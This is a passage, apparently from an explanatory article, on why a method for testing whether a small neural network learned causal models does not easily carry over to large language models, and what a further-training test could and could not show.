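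The method of testing also does not carry over easily to large language models. Researchers showed that the small network had not recalled its answers by withholding those answers from its training, and the decoders needed 57,049 SCMs with known weights to learn from. No researcher has a comparable list for a large language model's knowledge of medicine or the weather. Mohammadpour and Franke say that their results do not transfer directly to large models, and Butkus calls the extension to real language models an open question. Researchers could train an existing large model further on text about invented worlds and withhold some of the answers. This would test whether it can build a causal model from that kind of text, but not whether it had already built one from the prose in its original training.
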